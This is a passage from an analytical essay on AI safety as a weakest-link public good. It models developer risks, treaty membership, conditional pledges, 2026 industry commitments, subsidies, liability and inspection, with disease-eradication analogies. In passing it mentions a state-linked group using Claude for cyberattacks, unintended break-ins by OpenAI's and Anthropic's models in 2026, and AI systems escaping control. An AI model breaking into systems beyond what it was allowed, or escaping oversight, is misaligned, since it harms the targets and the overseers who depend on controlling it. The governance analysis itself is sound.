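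Even a method that everyone adopts can increase the danger. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose releasing an AI would earn its developer 1 and benefit nobody else, while a catastrophe would cost the developer 10 and the world as a whole 100. The developer releases it if the risk is below 10%, but release benefits the world only if the risk is below 1%. If a new method reduces the risk from 20% to 5%, the developer releases the AI, and the world faces a 5% risk it would otherwise have avoided.

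### Many fronts to defend

A more ambitious best-shot argument is that a careful leader could use its stronger AI to protect everyone from a reckless developer's AI. The stronger AI might find software flaws before an attacker does, detect an escaped system or design a vaccine. If these defenses worked well enough, the reckless developer's failure would no longer harm everyone, and AI safety would stop being a weakest-link good.

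Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, explain why the defender's task is hard. Their model has several fronts, and the attacker needs to win only one of them, while the defender has to hold them all. As Chowdhury et al. (2016) put it in their discussion of terrorism, the attackers have a best-shot technology and the defenders a weakest-link one. If the attacker spends a on a front and the defender spends d, the front holds with probability

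d / (a + d)

The defender's chance of success is the product of these probabilities over all the fronts. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, give formulas for the equilibrium. When the defender values success ten times as much as the attacker does, they yield:

| Fronts | How often the defender fights | Chance of holding every front | Defender's expected payoff (attacker's prize = 1) |
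|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 91% | 8.3 |
| 4 | Always | 68% | 4.3 |
| 10 | Always | 39% | 0.4 |
| 21 | Half the time | 18% | 0 |
| 101 | A tenth of the time | 4% | 0 |

With n fronts, the defender always fights only if it values success at least n − 1 times as much as the attacker does. If it values success less than that, it sometimes gives up and spends nothing, because holding every front would cost as much as success is worth. Clark and Konrad find that with enough fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if it has an advantage on each one.

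Kovenock and colleagues tested the model with 96 students at Purdue University, who attacked or defended four targets. As the theory predicts, attackers won more often when their prize was larger. But both sides spent too much, and attackers concentrated on a single target almost 45% of the time, although the theory predicts that they would spread their effort evenly.

A stronger AI could help the defender by reducing the resources needed for protection. In the model, cutting this requirement to a tenth has the same effect on the chance of success as making success ten times as valuable. The chance of holding all ten fronts then rises from 39% to 91%. With a hundred fronts, it falls back to 37%, so the defender's advantage has to grow about as fast as the number of fronts to maintain the same chance of success.

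The model is too pessimistic when one piece of work protects many fronts. A programmer who fixes a flaw in widely used software doesn't have to find it again for each user. The model is also too pessimistic when a breach does only local damage, since a defender who saves nine hospitals out of ten has achieved a lot. The model fits best when a single breach would be enough to cause a global catastrophe and each front needs its own protection.

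Recent evidence on whether AI favors attack or defense is mixed. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work, and had broken into only a few. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, so much depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the repair.

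### What a careful leader would need

The leader needs enough time to spread its defenses before others catch up. Suppose it finds a dangerous flaw in 10,000 important systems, and half of those still exposed install the repair every three months. After a year, 625 would still be exposed, and it would take more than three years for the expected number to fall below one. Defenses that people must manufacture and distribute, such as vaccines, could take longer still. If a reckless developer is only a year behind, the leader may have solved the problem in its laboratory but not yet protected everyone else when that developer catches up.

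Trying to stay ahead can also make the leader more dangerous. In the example with independent risks, a careful leader that blocked half of the other developers' catastrophes would lower the total risk from 13.5% to 7.4%. But if hurrying raised its own risk from 1% to about 7.6%, the benefit would disappear.

Under a strict common threshold, the leader's defense wouldn't protect anyone from a rival's loss of control. If the leader went further than the rival and survived, the threshold must be higher than either had reached, so the rival's AI would have been safe too. If the leader didn't survive, it would have caused the catastrophe itself. Defense by a leader makes sense against separate mistakes and deliberate misuse, but not against a flaw that everyone shares. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects the argument for essentially this reason. It doesn't think a careful leader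 using methods like today's could build a safe superintelligence to defend with.

Other people must also be able to trust the leader. Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal problem" for the danger that making an AI more obedient helps the people who control it to misuse it, if they want to. A system that could defend every country's computer networks could probably also break into them, so rival governments might see the protection as a threat and speed up their own programs. The unintended break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 suggest that good intentions wouldn't be enough either.

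## What each additional participant in an AI agreement is worth

If one careful leader can't protect everyone, other developers have to accept limits too. They probably won't all join an agreement at once, so governments need to know how much safety each new member would add. That depends on how the developers' risks combine.

### Five developers joining one at a time

Suppose five equally capable developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe outside an agreement and a 1% chance inside it. As they join, the total risk changes as follows:

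| Members | Independent risks | Common threshold | First system, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 35% | 10% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 10% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% | 1% |

If the risks are independent, each new member multiplies the chance of survival by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, so each is worth slightly more than the one before. The first removes 5.9 percentage points of risk and the fifth removes 8.6. An agreement of four provides about three-quarters of the benefit of a complete one.

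With a common threshold, an agreement among four of the five developers provides no benefit, because the fifth can still go as far as before. If only the first system matters, each member removes 1.8 points of risk, as long as its precautions don't slow it down. If precautions made members half as likely as outsiders to finish first, the first member would remove 1 point and the fifth would remove 3.

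A government may not know whether the risks are independent or share a threshold. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should put the risk at 25.5% with no members, 11.8% with four and 3% with five. The first four members provide about 60% of the benefit and the fifth provides the other 40%, so it makes sense to start without the fifth developer while still trying to bring it in.

Suppose each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe and each member must spend 7 on precautions. With independent risks, the first to join lowers its expected loss from a catastrophe by only 5.9, so it would rather stay out. Once two have joined, the third lowers its expected loss by 7.1, so it gains by joining, as do the fourth and fifth. With a common threshold, no developer gains by joining until the other four have joined.

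### The last holdout

Suppose four developers have joined under a common threshold and can't withdraw. Each would gain 9 if the fifth joined, so the fifth could demand up to 36 from them, although its precautions would cost only 7. If the four are instead free to drop their precautions, each gets 2 from a complete agreement and nothing from a failed one, so together they would pay at most 8. When early members can't withdraw, every developer therefore has a reason to wait and join last.

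With independent risks, the fifth developer's participation is worth 8.6 to each of the others instead of 9. But they can do without it, because their own precautions have already cut the risk from 41% to 13.5%.

A holdout can make large demands only if the others believe it might refuse to join. In the example with a common threshold, the fifth developer gains 2 by joining, so its threat to refuse would be a bluff. The threat is more believable from a developer that doubts the danger or badly wants to win the race.

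### Coverage and universal membership

Nearly 200 states could join a treaty on AI, but very few have a frontier developer. According to Chatham House, a research institute in London, the companies that build frontier models and supply their chips and computing power are overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts the billions of people who emit greenhouse gases with a handful of frontier laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter".

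Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, sees even more concentration and argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. But their lead may be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

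An AI agreement has to cover everyone who could cause a catastrophe, which may be far fewer parties than could sign it. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier development, while a treaty among 190 states that left them out would cover hardly any. Other countries matter if they supply something developers need, as Taiwan does with advanced chips, or if a developer could move there to escape the rules.

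Trying to include every state can also weaken the terms. Chatham House warns that the United Nations, which works by consensus, may negotiate on AI down to the lowest common denominator. Suppose the choice is between a weak agreement that lowers all five developers' risks from 10% to 8% and a strong one that lowers four of them to 1%:

| Agreement | Independent risks | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|
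| Weak, with all five | 34% | 8% |
| Strong, with four | 13.5% | 10% |

The strong agreement is much better if the risks are independent, but the weak one is slightly better if there is a common threshold, because it restrains the developer who would otherwise go furthest.

### More capable actors every few months

The group an agreement has to cover also grows. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, many people will be able to do within half a year what only a few companies can do today.

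Suppose all five developers have joined and their risks are independent, so the total risk is 4.9%. An outsider then releases an equally capable model, and a hundred groups adapt it, each with a separate 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk rises to 14%, about the same as if one of the five had never joined. With a common threshold, the copies add no risk unless somebody develops one further than the original developers did.

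The effect of a pause on this gap depends on why open-weight models keep up. A four-month pause at the frontier would let their developers catch up if they make progress independently, but would slow them down too if they rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports measures against unauthorized distillation and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Both would make outsiders take longer to catch up.

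Researchers at GovAI, quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*, conclude that controlling which systems people develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend also preparing society to limit the harm. If one actor's failure no longer harmed everyone, an agreement would need fewer members to be useful.

### Restraint by one developer

When risks are independent, a developer that adopts precautions alone lowers the total risk from 41% to 35%, and its precautions help whatever the others do. If the risk depends on a common threshold instead, a developer's precautions make no difference unless it is the one going furthest. A leader that stops three months ahead of its nearest rival can delay progress at the frontier by about three months.

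A developer that pauses alone can increase the total risk if only the first system matters. Suppose one developer has a 1% risk, its four rivals each have a 10% risk, and all five are equally likely to finish first. The total risk is 8.2%. If the careful developer pauses and its chance of finishing first drops from 20% to 10%, the total risk rises to 9.1%. Even if the pause reduced its own system's risk to zero, the total would rise to 9%.

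This argument works only for a developer that is already much safer than its rivals. If all five started with a 10% risk and one halved its chance of winning while cutting its risk to 1%, the total risk would fall from 10% to 9.1%. But a developer may wrongly believe it is the safe one, and several may believe this at once.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

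The condition about a lead makes sense if only the first system matters, because a company six months ahead can spend part of that lead on safety and still finish first. But the condition also means the company promises the least restraint when the race is closest. With a common threshold, pausing without a lead may be useless, but it doesn't raise the risk.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, discusses a similar provision, which lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. He welcomes a rule that is conditional and public, but points out that this one relaxes a commitment instead of reducing harm. If every developer had such a rule, one careless company could allow all the others to lower their safeguards.

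Restraint by one company can also influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that after a few such messages those companies usually take more interest in that practice.

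One recent case seems to support him. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Alberto reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to do the same. But a developer can match this kind of commitment without falling behind its rivals, so the case doesn't show that they would also copy a long pause.

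Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to build superintelligence to set a good example also induces others to race. He notes that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without leading, though a weaker one. If so, the extra influence from leading has to justify the extra speed it brings to the whole field.

### What a six-week delay achieves

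Anthropic later showed some restraint without waiting for its rivals. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in such a close race.

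Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The delay affects one training run, while research inside the company continues. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 15 for the effect to reach the full six weeks.

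Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to make future ones more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
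|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the shorter wait assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All the figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a modest rule covering every model can matter more than a longer delay to a single training run.

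Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original training schedule, so they can't check that Anthropic delayed anything. The blog adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure is good evidence that some delay happened, but not that it was long enough for the safety work.

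The delay may still have reduced Anthropic's own risk. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article, reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were changing roles. Where developers' risks are independent, this work helps even if no rival slows down.

### Minimum participation

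A treaty can protect its early members with a minimum participation clause, which makes obligations binding only once a stated number or share of parties has joined. The Paris Agreement, for example, required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions before it took effect. A share of the harmful activity is often a better test than a number of countries, because many small members might account for very little of that activity.

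Suppose the five developers have independent risks and the precautions cost each member 10. None would adopt them alone, because that would lower its own expected loss by at most 8.6. If the agreement takes effect only when all five join, any one refusal keeps the risk at 41%, so each gains 26 by joining. If four are enough, one developer can stay out and still benefit from the others' precautions, and the risk then falls only to 13.5%.

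Requiring all five therefore gives a lower average risk only if the chance that any of them refuses is below about 24%. A clause requiring all five leads to a risk of 4.9% if it succeeds and 41% if it fails, while a clause requiring four leads to 13.5%.

With a common threshold, an agreement of four wouldn't lower the total risk, so the clause has to require all five. If one refuses, the others lose nothing by abandoning the agreement, which makes their threat to do so believable. With independent risks, the four would each gain 17.4 from going ahead without the fifth, so the fifth may expect them to lower the requirement after it refuses.

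Demanding complete participation gives every required member a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, haven't done so, so the treaty is still not in force.

### Promises that depend on what others do

Developers can also promise to do as much as the others. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, analyze promises that nobody can break. Each player deposits money in a smart contract, a program that carries out fixed rules on a shared digital ledger, and chooses a rule that sets their contribution based on what the others contribute. The program finds a set of contributions that satisfies every player's rule, pays those contributions from the deposits and returns the rest of the money.

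For a weakest-link good, the best rule is to match the lowest contribution among the others. As with the institution in Innsbruck, a player who promises this can't waste any effort. If everyone makes this promise, they can all give the highest amount, but everyone giving nothing would also satisfy the promises, so the program has to choose the best of the possible results.

This looks like a precise version of "we stop if all stop". It removes the fear of acting alone, which ruined cooperation in the Texas experiments. But the proof assumes identical players who know one another's payoffs. If one developer prefers very weak precautions, everyone who promised to match the lowest level drops to it too. Even the complete groups in Innsbruck fell short of the highest effort, so people may not use a safe promise as well as the theory predicts.

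For an aggregate-effort good, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average contribution of the others, rounded down. Suppose five players can each give up to 10, and one always gives nothing. If the other four start at 10, each sees an average of 7.5 and drops to 7. They then drop to 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This leaves the free rider with no contributions to benefit from, so it does better to take part.

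But if one player refuses anyway, under this rule the other four give up what they could have achieved without it. In the AI example with independent risks, four developers can cut the risk from 41% to 13.5% without the fifth, so a promise that depends on everybody can forgo a large reduction in risk. Such a promise makes sense when partial restraint is useless.

A smart contract also can't directly enforce an AI company's restraint. The company could deposit money that it would lose by breaking its promise, but somebody would have to determine whether it had done so. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers state in advance what warning would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. He suggests financial bonds that developers would forfeit if they failed to act.

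According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. In June 2026, the blog dismissed it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. Such a pledge can still be useful if the other companies want to stop and are held back only by the fear of stopping alone. But it lets each company appear willing to stop without anyone finding out whether it would.

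A joint promise to slow down may also be illegal. UA.News notes that authorities could treat such an agreement between competitors as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of the US Congress whether it would be lawful. A law requiring all the competitors to slow down would avoid this problem for the companies it covers.

### Who the proposals of 2026 would cover

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request concerns the whole frontier, though employees can't commit their companies.

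*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September, each covering more actors. First, frontier companies would admit independent evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

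*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Governments were less willing. According to Alberto, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and exclude it from global AI governance.

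Later that month, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that sign are supposed to monitor their models, set up an internal oversight team, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The six companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

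The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so it could do a lot of good if their risks are independent. It doesn't limit how far or how fast they develop AI, and no Chinese developer signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on standards, each of the six companies could satisfy the accord with a different level of care.

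The United States and China have taken a smaller step together. Amodei's November essay welcomes the White House's moves to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline includes the two most important countries but doesn't require either to hold back. It could still reduce risk if a warning from one country led developers in the other to stop and check their systems.

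| Step | Whom it covers | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Individual signatories | Nothing yet |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, with a matching promise from OpenAI | Nothing directly; outsiders check the company's practices |
| White House accord, September | Six US companies | Unsafe practices, by voluntary controls |
| US–China hotline, September | Two governments | Nothing |
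| Pretraining delay, November | Anthropic | The start of one training run |

On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to UA.News, the ceiling would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of each new level before reaching it. This fits the common-threshold model well, because a ceiling restrains whichever developer would go furthest. But every developer would have to measure capability the same way, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate the company's suggested measure differently.

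Amodei prefers a US law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. UA.News points out that he doesn't say where the line would be. If the line moved up with the frontier, an open-weight developer four months behind might stay exempt even after reaching the capability level that had worried lawmakers four months earlier. A fixed line would avoid this, but it would cover more developers every year.

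A US law would also leave out developers in China. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, especially if it limits China's access to chips. Lifland expects safety to take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

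Even the lower end of Amodei's estimate would use up a lead of 6 to 12 months, unless chip restrictions also slowed China. His plan is therefore much stronger if risks are independent, because restraint by American companies then helps even after a Chinese developer catches up. With a common threshold, an agreement without China would mainly provide more time.

Chatham House doubts that the United States and China will accept binding limits soon. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. The institute thinks a lasting agreement may come only after a crisis. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against relying on a crisis, because climate disasters have rarely led to political change in proportion to the harm. The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei to call for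 a slower pace, but by early December it hadn't led to a binding limit on any developer.

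## Bringing in and holding the last participants

If members' efforts add up, a treaty can do a lot of good before the last participant joins, but if the lowest effort decides the outcome, the members will fail unless they change that participant's behavior. They can pay it, punish it or inspect it. Governments have long faced this problem with infectious diseases, because no country can safely stop vaccinating while a virus survives in another.

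### Smallpox and polio

In 1967, smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year, and about thirty countries had yet to eliminate it. That year the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate the disease, which cost about $300 million. Countries where smallpox was endemic paid roughly two-thirds, and foreign donors paid the rest. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine. The United States was spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, so eradication would soon have saved it money even if it had paid for the whole campaign.

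Bangladesh had its last case in 1975, Ethiopia in 1976 and Somalia in October 1977. WHO declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980.

Cases of wild polio have fallen by 99.9% since the campaign against the virus began in 1988, according to Sentinel Assam's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026), but the virus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives the figures for 2025. For 2026, Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) gives the Afghan figure, and Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026) gives the Pakistani one.

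| Cases of wild polio | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 21 | 42 (late October) |
| Pakistan | 31 | 9 (early November) |
| World | 52 | 51 |

The Afghan count is open to some dispute. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42* (2026) says the country's health ministry reportedly regarded some cases as suspected, not confirmed.

Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox was, for medical reasons. Smallpox caused a visible rash, so teams could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, and one dose gave good protection. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 51 paralytic cases may mean 10,000 infections, most of them unnoticed. Children also need several doses of the polio vaccine.

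Politics has made the task harder. According to VOA, Afghanistan had only two polio cases in 2022 and six in 2023. In September 2024 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination, though they still allow vaccination at mosques and other fixed sites. Afghan authorities blame the recent rise on refugees returning from Pakistan. The ban and the returns could both be contributing, since the ban leaves more children unprotected and returning families can bring the virus. In Pakistan, some parents refuse the vaccine and militants attack vaccination teams. UA.News' *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start of 2026* (2026) mentions an attack in September that killed two police officers guarding vaccinators.

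Lack of money can't be the main explanation. The service organization Rotary International says that it alone has given more than $3 billion to fight polio, ten times the cost of the smallpox campaign before adjusting for inflation. Drawing on Barrett's book, Anomaly argues that weakest-link goods give every country a reason to support fragile states, since a failed state may be the weak link. That is a good reason to help a government that can't run a vaccination campaign, but it's less useful when a government could let vaccinators into people's homes and forbids it.

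### Paying the reluctant member

Caparrós and Finus analyze payments of this kind in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*. In their model, players first decide whether to join a coalition. Members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while outsiders choose for themselves.

If the players differ and can't pay one another, no coalition that raises the lowest effort is stable. Such a coalition has to include the player who wants the least effort, and that player would be better off outside it. If the players can pay one another, there is always a stable coalition that raises the lowest effort and leaves everyone better off than with no agreement. Sometimes it includes all the players.

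The payments first give each member as much as it would get by leaving, then divide whatever is left among the members. If there isn't enough money to give every member that much, no other division of it can hold the coalition together.

In the earlier example of five agents, the fifth values success at 2 instead of 10, which limits the group to a 50% chance of success under the minimum rule. Suppose the other four pay 76% of the fifth agent's costs. A unit of effort then costs the fifth agent 0.24 instead of 1, and its preferred effort rises from 0.7 to 2.1 units, which is the group's optimum. The subsidy costs the other four about 0.4 each.

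| | No subsidy | 76% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 88% |
| Payoff to each of the four | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Payoff to the fifth | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The four could save money by offering a flat fee instead of the subsidy. A total of about 0.7 would compensate the fifth agent for doing its full share, while the subsidy would cost 1.6. But the fifth could take the fee and not increase its effort. The subsidy gives it an incentive to do more, as long as the others can measure its effort.

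Under the sum rule, donors can choose whom to help. Giving the same 76% subsidy to any one of the four keener agents would raise success from 90% to 98%, and if one refused, donors could ask another. Similarly, a government that wants to pay for emissions cuts can go wherever a tonne is cheapest to cut. Under the minimum rule, donors need the reluctant agent to accept.

The donors may also free ride on one another. If one of the four left a complete agreement, the rest would still raise success to 87.5%, and the one that left would no longer have to pay. The complete agreement is unstable because the amounts each of the five could get by leaving alone add up to 27.0, more than the 26.4 they produce together. In the stable agreement, one of the keen agents pays the reluctant one and the other three pay nothing.

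| Values of the five agents | No agreement | Best for the group | Stable agreement with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 50% | 88% | One keen agent and the reluctant one: 83% |
| 34, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 88% | All five: 88% |

In the second row, one very keen agent pays all the others. It can't rely on anyone else to pay, so full membership is stable. This matches Caparrós and Finus's general finding that a single very keen player makes agreement easier and a single very reluctant one makes it harder. Several worried governments facing one unconcerned AI developer would be closer to the first row. Even there, free riding among the donors does limited damage, since 83% is far better than 50%.

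### A developer who isn't poor

The subsidy works because cost holds the fifth agent back. An ambitious AI developer may be able to afford precautions easily but still refuse them because they would slow it down. Suppose safeguards cost a company $1 billion a year, and it expects to lose another $20 billion in profit by falling behind its rivals. With a 76% subsidy, adopting the safeguards would still leave it $20.24 billion worse off. Compensating it fully would cost $21 billion, and other companies would then have a reason to seem reckless too.

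Most of that $20 billion loss would disappear if the rivals slowed down at the same time. For a company that mainly fears falling behind, assurance that its rivals will slow down too therefore matters more than money. But a company that wants to win the race would lose its chance under any agreement that worked, so neither payment nor assurance is likely to be enough to persuade it to join.

Help is more promising for countries and companies that lack the means to be careful. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the incentives researchers have suggested and finds trade and sharing AI's benefits the most promising. Sharing benefits could attract countries with no frontier developer, whose cooperation matters if they host data centers or supply parts for chips. Richer members could also pay for security against theft, which would help developers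 that are careful but have few resources.

### Strict liability and due care

If payment fails, a court could make participants pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less than a required level of care. Varian finds that the best rule depends on how efforts combine.

Suppose two agents each value a working system at 10, and effort costs each of them 1 per unit. Suppose also that the sum rule applies and a court makes the first agent pay the second 10 whenever the system fails. The second gets 10 either way, so it puts in no effort. The first now loses 20 from a failure instead of 10, so it puts in 3 units and the system works 95% of the time, which is the best outcome for the two together.

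Under the minimum rule, the same court order makes the system fail every time. The second agent is fully compensated, so it again has no reason to be careful and does nothing, and the first agent's effort cannot make up for this.

A negligence rule solves this problem by setting a standard of due care. The court requires 2.3 units from each agent, which is the best level for the pair, and anyone who falls short must pay for the other's loss if the system fails. If the second agent complies, the first gets 6.7 by complying and only 1.6 by cutting its effort to 1 unit. Varian adds that with a legal standard, everyone knows which of the many equilibria to expect. The negligence rule also works when the outcome depends on the sum of efforts, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows how efforts combine.

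Liability can also bring the reluctant fifth agent up to the group's optimum, but it would leave the agent with a payoff of −0.4, compared with 1.3 under the subsidy. The agent would therefore rather be beyond the court's reach. A national court can enforce liability against a company that has to stay in the country, but it can do little about a foreign developer with no assets there.

For AI, strict liability fits harm from one developer's separate mistake, because the developer pays for its own hazard and the victims are mostly members of the public who couldn't have prevented it. Due care fits better when several parties have to do their part. For example, if a developer has to repair a flaw and a hospital has to install the repair, promising to compensate the hospital for all its losses gives it less reason to install the repair quickly.

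It is hard to decide how much care is due. The court in Varian's model knows the best level of effort, but nobody knows where a common danger threshold for AI would lie. If the court required only 0.7 units in the five-agent example, everyone could meet the standard and owe nothing, yet success would be only 50% likely.

Companies also can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing that much damage. The expected harm is $160 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider only about 3% of the harm.

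Friedman would make the other frontier companies pay for damage that the company responsible can't cover. Each company's share would depend on how risky it appeared, based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. If five companies were worth $500 billion each, this would make the industry bear up to 16% of the damage instead of 3%. Every company would also have a reason to watch the others, and Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law.

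This could help with a weakest link, because careful companies would pay for the least careful one's failure and so would want to prevent it. It could also tempt a company to take more risks at its rivals' expense. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. His plan can be combined with either strict liability or negligence, but it has little effect if courts rarely find AI companies liable. Liability alone also can't give companies enough reason to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no court would be left to collect damages.

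### Catching every violator

Payments and penalties depend on knowing who has done their part. Suppose ten participants break an agreement, and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each one and making it comply. Under the sum rule, inspectors recover 90% of the missing effort on average. Under the minimum rule, one undetected violator is enough to keep the outcome low, and the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

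Inspectors would need about a 99% chance of catching each violator to have a 90% chance of catching all ten. A second round of inspections could achieve this if it had a 90% chance of catching anyone the first round missed. That helps only if the violators can't do irreversible harm between rounds.

These figures assume that the violators hide independently. If they all used the same trick, inspectors might find all ten or none. Penalties can also reduce the number of violators, and with only one violator, the chance of full compliance is 90% under either rule. Deterring violations, rather than relying on inspectors to find them all, is therefore especially valuable under the minimum rule.

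It matters little if a country secretly emits 5% more greenhouse gas than it reports, but an AI developer who secretly passes a danger threshold may leave no time for a correction.

### What AI treaties would check

Most proposed AI treaties would start by counting computation, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find than software. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would have banned training above a fixed amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues find that proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

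Their own proposal is a conditional treaty that would allow development above the threshold only under close supervision. National AI safety institutes would test each model during training. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Auditors would check the developer's security and risk-management procedures. To find developers who hadn't reported themselves, governments would track chip sales and electricity use, require cloud companies to identify their customers, and inspect data centers.

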